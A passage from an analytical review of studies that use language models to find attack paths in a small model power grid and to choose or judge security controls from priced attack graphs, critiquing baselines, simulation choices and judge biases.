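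Repeating GARAGE costs a few cents, but the expert time needed to review the results would cost much more. The best-scoring graphs for the four cars contain 12 to 21 nodes and 39 to 59 links each, and an expert would have to check every node and link for invented parts.

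## Attack paths in a small model power grid

In *LLM-Guided Cyber-Physical Attack Path Identification in Smart Grids*, Elshazly, Roberts and colleagues (2026), from Tennessee Tech University and the Lebanese American University, asked language models which parts of a small power grid matter most and how an intruder might reach them. They then compared the answers with a simulation of the physical damage when each part failed. In the GARAGE study, by contrast, a language model judged whether each attack step was valid.

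### How one failure becomes a blackout

When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines at once. Suppose three identical lines each carry 60 megawatts to a town and each can carry 80. If one fails, the other two have to carry 90 each. Protective devices disconnect them before they overheat, and the town loses all its power although two of the lines were undamaged. Engineers call this a *cascading failure*.

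Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, describe a simulation of such events. The program removes a component, recalculates the flow in every remaining line and disconnects lines that are badly overloaded. It repeats the last two steps until it has no more lines to disconnect. If the grid has split into parts, the program adjusts or shuts down generators in each part and, if necessary, cuts off consumers until supply matches demand. The size of the blackout is the total demand cut.

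A simulation like this can measure the harm an attack does, a measure missing from Ahmed's generated patterns for the water plant. But the result depends on the program used. Ciapessoni, Cirio and colleagues ran several widely used methods on one test grid in *Benchmarking Quasi-Steady State Cascading Outage Analysis Methodologies* (2018). They found common trends but also discrepancies, and concluded that an engineer's choice of tool can change the recommendations. In *Benchmarking and Validation of Cascading Failure Analysis Tools* (2016), an IEEE working group advises that validation studies should use historical data from real grids. Elshazly and colleagues do not report checking their simulation against such data.

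### The grid and the task

The test grid is the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard example in power engineering. A *bus* is a junction where lines, generators or consumers connect. According to Texas A&M University's *IEEE 14-Bus System*, the grid has five generators and 11 loads and is a simple approximation of the American Electric Power system as it was in February 1962.

The University of Washington's *14 Bus Power Flow Test Case* (1999) states that its data contain no line limits, so anyone simulating how overloaded lines drop out has to supply them. Elshazly and colleagues do not say which limits they used, if any, or how their ranking would change with different ones.

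The team added a communication network of routers connected to the buses. The language model receives a text description of the combined system that lists the buses and their roles, the power lines, the routers and the connections between them, but not how much power flows through the grid.

From this, the model writes STRIDE threats for the routers and their links and matches each one to ATT&CK techniques. It then names the most critical routers and buses and proposes attack paths that start in the communication network and end at a bus.

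The reference answer comes from a simulation that makes each bus and each router fail in turn. Each failure's score combines the demand cut off with the loss of efficiency in the power and communication networks. The model's input doesn't include these scores, so the model can't copy the answer.

The team tested three small open models from 2024: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5 (14 billion). They averaged the results over 1,000 runs with fixed prompts and compared versions with and without the threat reports.

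### Agreement on the critical nodes

Without threat reports, about one of the three routers the models picked as most critical was also in the simulation's top three (33% agreement). With the reports, two or three of their picks matched, depending on the model (66% to 100%).

Only Mistral reached 100%, naming the right three in every run. The 1,000 runs show that its answer for this grid is consistent, but not how well it would do on another grid.

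The results for buses look high partly because the grid is so small. Anyone who picks seven of the 14 buses at random will on average choose half of the seven most critical ones:

7 × 7/14 = 3.5 buses, or 50%

| | Average agreement by chance | Reported agreement with threat reports |
|---|---|---|
| Five most critical buses | 36% | over 80% |
| Seven most critical buses | 50% | about 85% (Mistral and Qwen) |

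Chance agreement is 50%, so an agreement of 85% is 35 points above chance, or 70% of the way from chance to a perfect score. On a grid of 250 buses, the same calculation would give a chance level of under 3%, and 85% would be a much stronger result.

Elshazly and colleagues simulated 10,000 random selections, show the chance level in their charts, and conclude that the models' results are well above it. A random list would match or beat six correct buses out of seven only about 1.5% of the time, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation for that result. But the team had 18 such results with threat reports, across three models, three list lengths and two kinds of node, and it mostly quotes the best.

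The study also compares its critical-node lists only with random selection, which is a weak baseline. A simple rule, such as naming the buses with the most connections, would probably beat chance without a language model.

Roy and Hylviu (2026), in *A Machine-Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power-Communication Networks*, compared simple rules for ranking components with an ordinary machine learning program trained on the results of a failure simulator. They used a grid of 118 buses with a communication network, 446 components in all, and scored each ranking by how closely it matched the simulator's, with 1 as a perfect match. The program scored 0.838. Ranking components by their number of connections scored 0.648, and ranking them by how many shortest routes pass through them scored 0.689.

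The simple rules did better at the top of the list. Both matched three of the simulator's ten most critical components, as many as the trained program, and a version that gave extra weight to gateway devices matched five. A simple rule can therefore be hardest to beat on a short list of critical nodes, which is what the Tennessee study scores.

### Why threat reports might help

Elshazly and colleagues conclude that the threat reports, together with the grid's layout, contain signals that correlate with the simulated damage. It is hard to see where such signals would come from, because the system description they outline covers roles and connections but not products, software versions or known flaws. Most of what a model can write about a particular router therefore concerns its position in the network.

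Writing the reports makes the model work through the routers and their connections before it ranks them. The gain may come from this extra step, as in chain-of-thought prompting, and have little to do with security knowledge. Replacing the threat reports with a plain summary of each router's connections could have tested this. GARAGE's results with and without retrieval showed that extra material doesn't always help.

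The team's scoring of the routers may also have favoured this result. Part of the score measures how much less efficient the communication network becomes when a node fails. A well-connected router can therefore rank high even if its failure cuts off few consumers, and a model that picks out well-connected routers will match the ranking. The study's best result, Mistral's 100%, is for routers, and it may depend less on physical damage than the team's term "physics-grounded" implies.

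This grid is a standard example, so it may also have appeared in the models' training data. Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026), in *PS-HalluBench*, found that GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, correctly answered only 63% of questions about the layout of standard IEEE grids from memory. The small models have probably memorized less, but the team did not renumber or alter the grid to rule out memorization.

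### Matching whole paths

The team had no simulation of complete attacks, so it used ordinary programs to build three sets of reference paths. The first set followed connections without preference. The second favoured nodes with high threat scores, which the team calculated from STRIDE and ATT&CK reports. The third, called "fusion-based", combined these scores with the simulated damage and was meant to approximate a realistic attacker.

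With threat reports, the nodes on Llama's and Mistral's paths were up to 60 to 65% similar to those on the fusion paths. Under a stricter measure that counted only paths with the same nodes in the same order, Mistral did best, with up to 48% of its paths matching. Without threat reports, all the models' paths became more like those that simply followed connections.

The fusion paths are a weaker reference than the simulated damage because they depend partly on threat scores. The models had used STRIDE and ATT&CK too, so some agreement would be expected even if neither was informative about attackers. The paper does not make clear whether the reference scores came from reports that the tested models had written. If they did, the models were partly being compared with their own reports.

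The reference programs also choose partly at random, so two runs of the same program can produce different paths. The study doesn't report how often two runs match, which would set a realistic upper limit for a model's score. A score of 48% would be almost perfect if two fusion runs matched each other half the time, but mediocre if they matched 95% of the time.

A match does not show that an intruder could follow the path either. The description of this grid does not specify any router software to break into, so a path is only a route through a diagram. By contrast, DefenseWeaver built its attack trees from detailed descriptions of components, and testers tried some of the paths on real cars.

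### How much time the model saves

| Method | Time per path |
|---|---|
| Language models | 40 to 90 seconds |
| Following connections only | 60 to 65 seconds |
| Using threat scores | 110 to 117 seconds |
| Fusion of threat scores and simulated damage | 344 to 355 seconds |

The team reports that the models take 75 to 85% less time than the fusion method. However, the damage simulation takes about 180 seconds of the fusion method's time, and an analyst would need to run it only once for an unchanged grid. Spread over ten paths, the simulation would add 18 seconds to each. The models would still be faster, but by a smaller margin.

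The other times are puzzling because following connections through a network this small should take a computer a fraction of a second, and the paper doesn't explain why it took a minute. Roy and Hylviu's simulator needed about 22 milliseconds per case on a laptop, so it could simulate all 446 single-component failures in about ten seconds. It is a different kind of simulator, so the times are not directly comparable, but they suggest simulation need not be the bottleneck on a grid of 14 buses.

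Elshazly and colleagues argue that simulation is less suited to quick assessment when attack scenarios change. But a grid's weak points also depend on how much power people are using. A line that is almost idle on a summer night may be close to its limit on a cold evening. A simulation can account for this, whereas the model has no basis for giving different answers because its description of the grid would be identical both times.

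### Lost communication and lost power

The Tennessee study addresses a gap in threat modelling, since a list of threats to routers does not show whether anyone would lose electricity. An attack in Poland on 29 December 2025 shows how large this gap can be. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), intruders attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms and damaged control equipment at the points where the farms connect to the grid. The grid operator lost communication with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but they kept producing electricity.

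On the same day, intruders tried to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Security software blocked their program, and the heat stayed on. CERT Polska still treats the attacks as a significant escalation. Losing remote control is serious because the operator may need it in the next emergency. But a threat model in which a disabled controller always means a blackout would have been wrong that day.

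A simulation can make the same mistake if it assumes too close a link between the two networks. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and Tivnan, 2014) compared a simple model, in which failures spread along connections, with three models that reflect how power grids behave. Earlier studies with simple models had reported that closer coupling of power and communication networks can make the system more vulnerable. The more realistic models showed the opposite in all but the most extreme case. Elshazly and colleagues do not explain what a failed router does to the bus it serves, although their router ranking depends on it.

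Connections alone are also a poor guide to the size of a blackout. Hines and colleagues simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and compared blackout sizes with a measure of how many generators each bus could still reach. The correlation was only 0.477, and many failures that barely affected the connections caused very large blackouts. The same limit applies to a language model given only a grid's layout.

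Some engineers start from the physical harm, as in Schneier's attack trees. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes a method from Idaho National Laboratory that aims to identify a utility's most essential processes. Engineers applying it to a grid would work out which losses of supply would be intolerable before asking a model how an intruder might cause them.

### Larger grids and physical data

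Elshazly and colleagues did not test a larger system and leave this to future work. *EPIGRIDS* (2026) documents seven suitable synthetic grids, free to use, with 250 to 78,484 buses. A larger grid would lower the chance level and make a ranking more useful, because an engineer can inspect 14 buses without help. It would also need a much longer description, and a small model may fail to use all of it correctly.

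The team also plans to give the models physical data, such as the simulated damage scores, and to fine-tune them on simulation results. Other studies suggest that physical data would help. Chowdhury and colleagues asked ten models, including Mistral-Nemo, 200 questions about power systems without letting them use tools. The models answered 39% correctly overall, but only 22% of those about violated limits, such as overloaded lines. When a question lacked the information needed to answer it, they gave a correct response only 41% of the time. The Tennessee models similarly had to name the most damaging failures without any data on power flows.

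Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-5.4 choose the best places for small generators in a local grid. The model found the best answer in 20% of cases by itself and in 70% when a program calculated the effects of its proposals over five rounds. A simple rule combined with the same program reached 55%, so the program accounted for much of the improvement.

Fine-tuning also works, at least on a familiar grid. In *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction*, Biswas and Naeini (2026) trained Llama 3, also at eight billion parameters, to predict how far a cascade would spread from the power flows in its first four steps. They simulated 30,000 cascades for each of two grids, used most of them for training, and sorted the outcomes into four sizes. Given the flows but not the layout, the reverse of the Tennessee set-up, the model reached an F1 of 0.90 on a 118-bus grid and 0.85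 on a 300-bus one. Adding the full layout raised each score by only 0.03.

A model trained on the smaller grid was right about 70% of the time on the larger one. Always naming the most common size would have been right 44% of the time, so some of the training carried over. Biswas and Naeini's best system, which combines the language model with a second network trained on the grid's layout, rose from 72% to 83% after it was given 1,000 simulated examples from the new grid. A utility that wanted this accuracy would have to simulate its own grid first. Elshazly and colleagues claimed that avoiding such simulation was the language model's main advantage.

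## Choosing defences from a given attack graph

*Structured but Fragile*, an August 2026 study, gives models a finished attack graph and a priced list of security controls and asks which controls to buy, whereas the Tennessee models had to find a grid's weak points themselves. Because the graph is supplied, a poor answer can't result from leaving out a component or inventing a flaw, which are common problems when a language model writes the threat model itself.

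### Two ways into the greenhouse

Suppose an attacker can reach the greenhouse controller through the heating firm's remote login or through the office computer, and that either route is certain to work without security controls. The grower can spend 3 units of money.

| Control | Route it protects | Cost | Attacker's remaining chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second login step | Remote login | 1 | 0.2 |
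| Remote access only when the grower switches it on | Remote login | 2 | 0.1 |
| Link that only lets data out to the office | Office computer | 2 | 0.3 |

The first two controls are the strongest and together cost 3. They cut the remote route to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 but leave the office route unprotected, so the attacker takes it. The second login step and the one-way link also cost 3 and leave chances of 0.2 and 0.3 on the two routes. This pair is the best choice because it puts a control on both routes.

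The study defines a good decision in the same way. It multiplies the chances along each path, as Miranda and colleagues did, and takes the chance on the weakest path as the risk:

risk = max over all paths of (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

DefenseWeaver also rates an attack tree by its easiest path. The rating reflects how likely the attacker is to reach the target, but not how much damage would follow.

### The seven scenarios

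Each node in these graphs is a stage of the attack, and each edge is the step from one stage to the next. Each edge lists the controls that make the step harder. A control has a direct cost in money and an indirect cost for the burden on daily operations, and each kind has its own budget. In a plant, the indirect cost could stand for lost production. Each control is also rated high, medium or low for its effectiveness and for the confidence in that estimate.

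Two scenarios are industrial, and the office and cloud scenarios include ransomware, a supply-chain compromise, cloud abuse and malware on payment terminals. The smaller industrial scenario has 6 nodes, 2 paths and 5 controls, and the larger has 15 nodes, 12 paths and 16 controls. These controls allow 32 and 65,536 combinations respectively, so an ordinary program could try every one in seconds. The study uses the small graphs to examine how models decide, since solving them doesn't require a model.

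ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each chose controls for up to four budgets per graph, which gave 27 combinations of graph and budget. The researchers compared their plans with four others:

- the exact optimum, which a conventional optimiser calculated
- a "greedy" plan, which buys the most effective controls until the money runs out, like the bad choice in the greenhouse
- a "coverage" plan, which buys the controls that appear on the most edges
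- a deliberately poor plan that still spends at least 80% of the direct budget

The optimiser used a score for each control, from 0.1 for high effectiveness and high confidence to 0.9 for low effectiveness and low confidence. The models were not given these scores. Lower scores are better, so a control with high effectiveness and low confidence (0.3) ranks above one with medium effectiveness and high confidence (0.4). A cautious engineer might prefer the second control, so a plan that misses the optimum isn't necessarily bad.

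### How good the choices were

The models' plans left a risk close to the optimum on the four simpler graphs, but clearly above it on the three more complex ones. The greedy and coverage plans were less consistent than the models' plans. The models therefore take the attack paths into account, at least when the paths are given to them.

The researchers then had four models (ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1) rate all eight plans without being told who had made them, using labels from "very bad" (1) to "excellent" (6). They repeated this with a prompt about strengths and weaknesses instead of risk reduction, and then again with numerical marks instead of labels.

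| Plan | Risk reduction, labels | Strengths and weaknesses, labels | Strengths and weaknesses, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 4.82 | 4.59 | 4.74 |
| Gemini | 4.63 | 4.65 | 4.81 |
| Grok | 4.56 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| ChatGPT | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.71 |
| Claude | 4.29 | 4.28 | 4.46 |
| Coverage | 3.91 | 3.70 | 4.25 |
| Greedy | 3.55 | 3.92 | 4.55 |
| Deliberately poor | 1.76 | 2.17 | 3.32 |

These averages pool all seven scenarios, so the industrial plans have no separate score. If complexity makes a graph harder, the 15-node plant is the industrial case where a model's plan most needs checking.

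Of the four models, Claude produced the plans closest to the optimum by calculated risk, but the judges gave them the lowest marks. When the researchers read the plans, they found that Claude had chosen controls with weak individual ratings that worked well together. The judges seem to have relied on the individual ratings. On the simpler graphs, they ranked Claude's plans about the same as the calculated risk did, but on the complex ones they ranked them about two places too low.

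Agreement between marks and calculated risk weakened in the same way. The correlation was −0.87 on the first graph and −0.27 on the seventh. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower risk always earned a higher mark. A second model is therefore least useful for checking the graphs that an engineer would most want checked.

### Changes of wording and label

Most of the fragility that the study's title refers to comes from how the plans were judged. Omitting the words "risk reduction" from the prompt was enough to put Gemini's plan ahead of the true optimum. Using numerical marks also narrowed the gap between the optimal plan and the deliberately poor one from 3.06 points to 1.42, and raised the greedy plan almost to the level of the models' plans.

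When the judges gave numerical marks, they all also preferred Gemini's plan for the payment-terminal scenario. The plan included a type of encryption that is well known for defending card payments but was not the best protection for the paths in this graph. The preference disappeared when the judges used labels instead. A judge assessing a plant could similarly reward a well-known safeguard that does little to protect that plant.

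Calling the deliberately poor plan "optimal defender" had the largest effect, raising its average score from 1.76 to 3.44. The plan then scored higher than the real optimum in 26% of cases, in 43% with the second prompt, and in 71% with numerical marks. Calling the real optimum "poor" lowered its score by 0.44 points.

The judge's explanation may not reveal such a bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges favoured answers labelled as expert work, and that their explanations rarely mentioned the label. A consultant's report titled "recommended configuration" could be favoured in the same way.

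The models' names mattered less. The researchers swapped the names on the four models' plans, so that each judge saw another model's plan labelled with the judge's own name. ChatGPT raised its marks by 0.33 points on average and Claude by 0.11, while Gemini and Grok lowered theirs by 0.26 and 0.19. With 27 comparisons per judge, these shifts could be due to chance. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that most judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as someone else's, but it mainly used a storytelling task.

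### What happens without the graph

The researchers also replaced the controls' names with labels such as "control_1" and "control_2". The marks hardly changed while the judges could still see the graph. Without the graph, the judges had little information beyond the ratings of the individual controls, and the greedy plan rose to first place with 5.42 while the optimum fell to 4.31.

The researchers conclude that models rely on the structure of the graph and not just on familiar names. But this test changed what the judges saw, so it is stronger evidence for judging than for choosing defences. Someone also has to draw the graph correctly. When the researchers asked models to rebuild the seven graphs from a description of the scenario, the list of controls and the number of nodes and edges, the rebuilt graphs scored 7.57 out of 10 for fidelity. Graphs rebuilt from only the names of the controls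 and the size of the graph still scored 6.03. The same four models gave these scores, so the scores are only a rough guide.

### Order and repetition

Each model answered one prompt per graph that included all the budgets, so the study does not show whether a model would choose the same controls if asked again. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* reports that models gave consistent risk ratings across separate conversations and accounts, but rating a described situation is easier than choosing controls that have to work together.

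The study also does not describe testing whether the order of the plans affected the results. The anonymous plans were labelled A to H, and in the naming experiment the true optimum was plan A. If the optimum always came first in the prompt, its position may have made it more likely to be chosen. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) found that as a list grows, models increasingly favour early options and become less accurate. It tested lists of five to 160 options, mostly with open-weight models and on tasks outside security. With 160 options, either shuffling the list several times and combining the answers or splitting the list into small groups raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on two of the tasks.

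The effect may be small here because the lists are short, at eight plans or 16 controls. It could matter much more for a tool that gives a model NIST's whole catalogue of controls.

### Leaving the search to a solver

Conventional optimisers have handled this problem for years. Zhang and Malacaria (2025), in *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support*, explain a method that assumes the attacker sees the defences and picks the best remaining path. Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities along a path into a sum, so a standard solver for linear problems can find the exact best set of controls without listing every path. Khouzani, Liu and Malacaria (2019), in *Scalable min-max multi-objective cyber-security optimisation over probabilistic attack graphs*, typically solved graphs of 20,000 nodes in under four minutes.

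*Structured but Fragile* also asked four chatbots to write such an optimiser, and ran the programs on 36 generated graphs of 10 to 90 nodes. Every run that finished within the limit of 25 minutes per graph found the optimum. ChatGPT's program timed out on one graph and Gemini's on seven. On the large graphs, even the best two programs, from Grok and Claude, were typically about eight times slower than the purpose-built optimiser. For a plant whose graph has a few dozen nodes, a slow program that finds the optimum would still be more useful than a quick plan that might miss it.

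Research outside security also supports this division of work. In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025), Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller gave models small problems of the same type as the grower's, where they had to pick the most valuable items within a limit. GPT-4o found the best answer 50% of the time by reasoning from a worked example, and 89% of the time when it wrote a program that called a solver. Wording mattered here too. The solver version's accuracy on route-planning problems fell from 86% to about 49% when the same problems were worded as everyday tasks.

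Newer models show a similar pattern. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 kinds of problem in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*. GPT-5.3-Codex got 70% of cases right when it described the problem to a solver and 63% when it wrote its own search method. When the researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3.2 for speed, its share of correct answers with a solver fell from 44% to 37%. They recommend letting the model state the variables, constraints and objective, and separately checking any shortcut it adds for speed.

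A solver cannot correct a badly stated problem. Many of the wrong answers that Wang and colleagues examined came from a constraint that the model had left out without flagging it. If the model omits the rule that the boiler can't be switched off in winter, for example, the solver can return a plan that is optimal for the problem as stated but lets the tomatoes freeze.

Models are getting better at the search itself, but a single unchecked attempt is still a poor substitute for a solver. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a set of 180 large planning problems from the research literature, programs written by Claude Fable 5 came within 1% of a commercial solver's result and ran at least as fast in 39% of cases, compared with 30% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. On the 50 hardest problems, repeated revision with feedback raised the best result from 51% to 78%.

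### Consequences for tools that recommend countermeasures

A ranked list of controls has the same weakness as the greedy plan. SMSI looks up its controls in a mapping table and scores each one separately, so the top entries could all protect the same attack path. A tool that is given the attack paths and the budget can avoid this, but only if it chooses the controls as a set.

Two other systems use the model for a narrower task. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (Huff, Dale and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate how strongly each of 42 security practices supports the defences in ATT&CK. An optimiser then picks the final set within the budget. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) uses a model to propose responses to an incident,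 which are checked against the system's constraints and their predicted effects. If a proposal fails the check, the method holds it back and collects feedback, for example from a digital twin.

The optimiser also needs numbers for each control's effect, which are as uncertain as the probabilities behind ASTRAL's risk scores. Zhang and Malacaria ask how anyone could measure the effectiveness of a firewall that nobody has breached. They calculate the risk under many possible values and choose the set of controls that does well across them. A plant could also try many values and see whether the recommended set changes.

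### Small graphs drawn by hand

Results from seven tidy graphs may not apply to a real plant, where nobody knows every path. The researchers reply that they based the scenarios on widely documented attacks and chose them for variety, not to reproduce a whole organisation. They use the optimum as a fixed reference for studying the models' behaviour, not as the truth about any network. They also point out that if a bad plan scores higher when renamed, that shows a bias whatever the quality of the graph.

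That reply works for the naming and wording experiments, but it is weaker for the finding that models choose nearly optimal defences, because real graphs are larger and the models' plans already fell short on the more complex of the seven test graphs. No independent experts judged the plans. The researchers inspected some themselves and argue that experts often disagree about such investments. That is true, but a plant engineer might have noticed a control that no operator would accept.

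They recommend giving models an explicit graph, using neutral and standardised prompts, asking for labels instead of numbers, combining several models and checking the result against an optimiser. The advice to combine models is the weakest part. In the experiment with numerical marks, all four judges gave the mislabelled poor plan a higher average than the real optimum, so averaging across the judges could not have removed the error.

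*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* sets a stricter limit for industrial systems. This joint guidance from CISA in the US, ASD's ACSC in Australia and other agencies warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It lists working out how to harden systems as a possible use of AI, but places that use in the business network, away from the controllers. In a plant, a decision about hardening can also be a safety decision, because a control that blocks an intruder may lock out the operator who needs to stop a pump.
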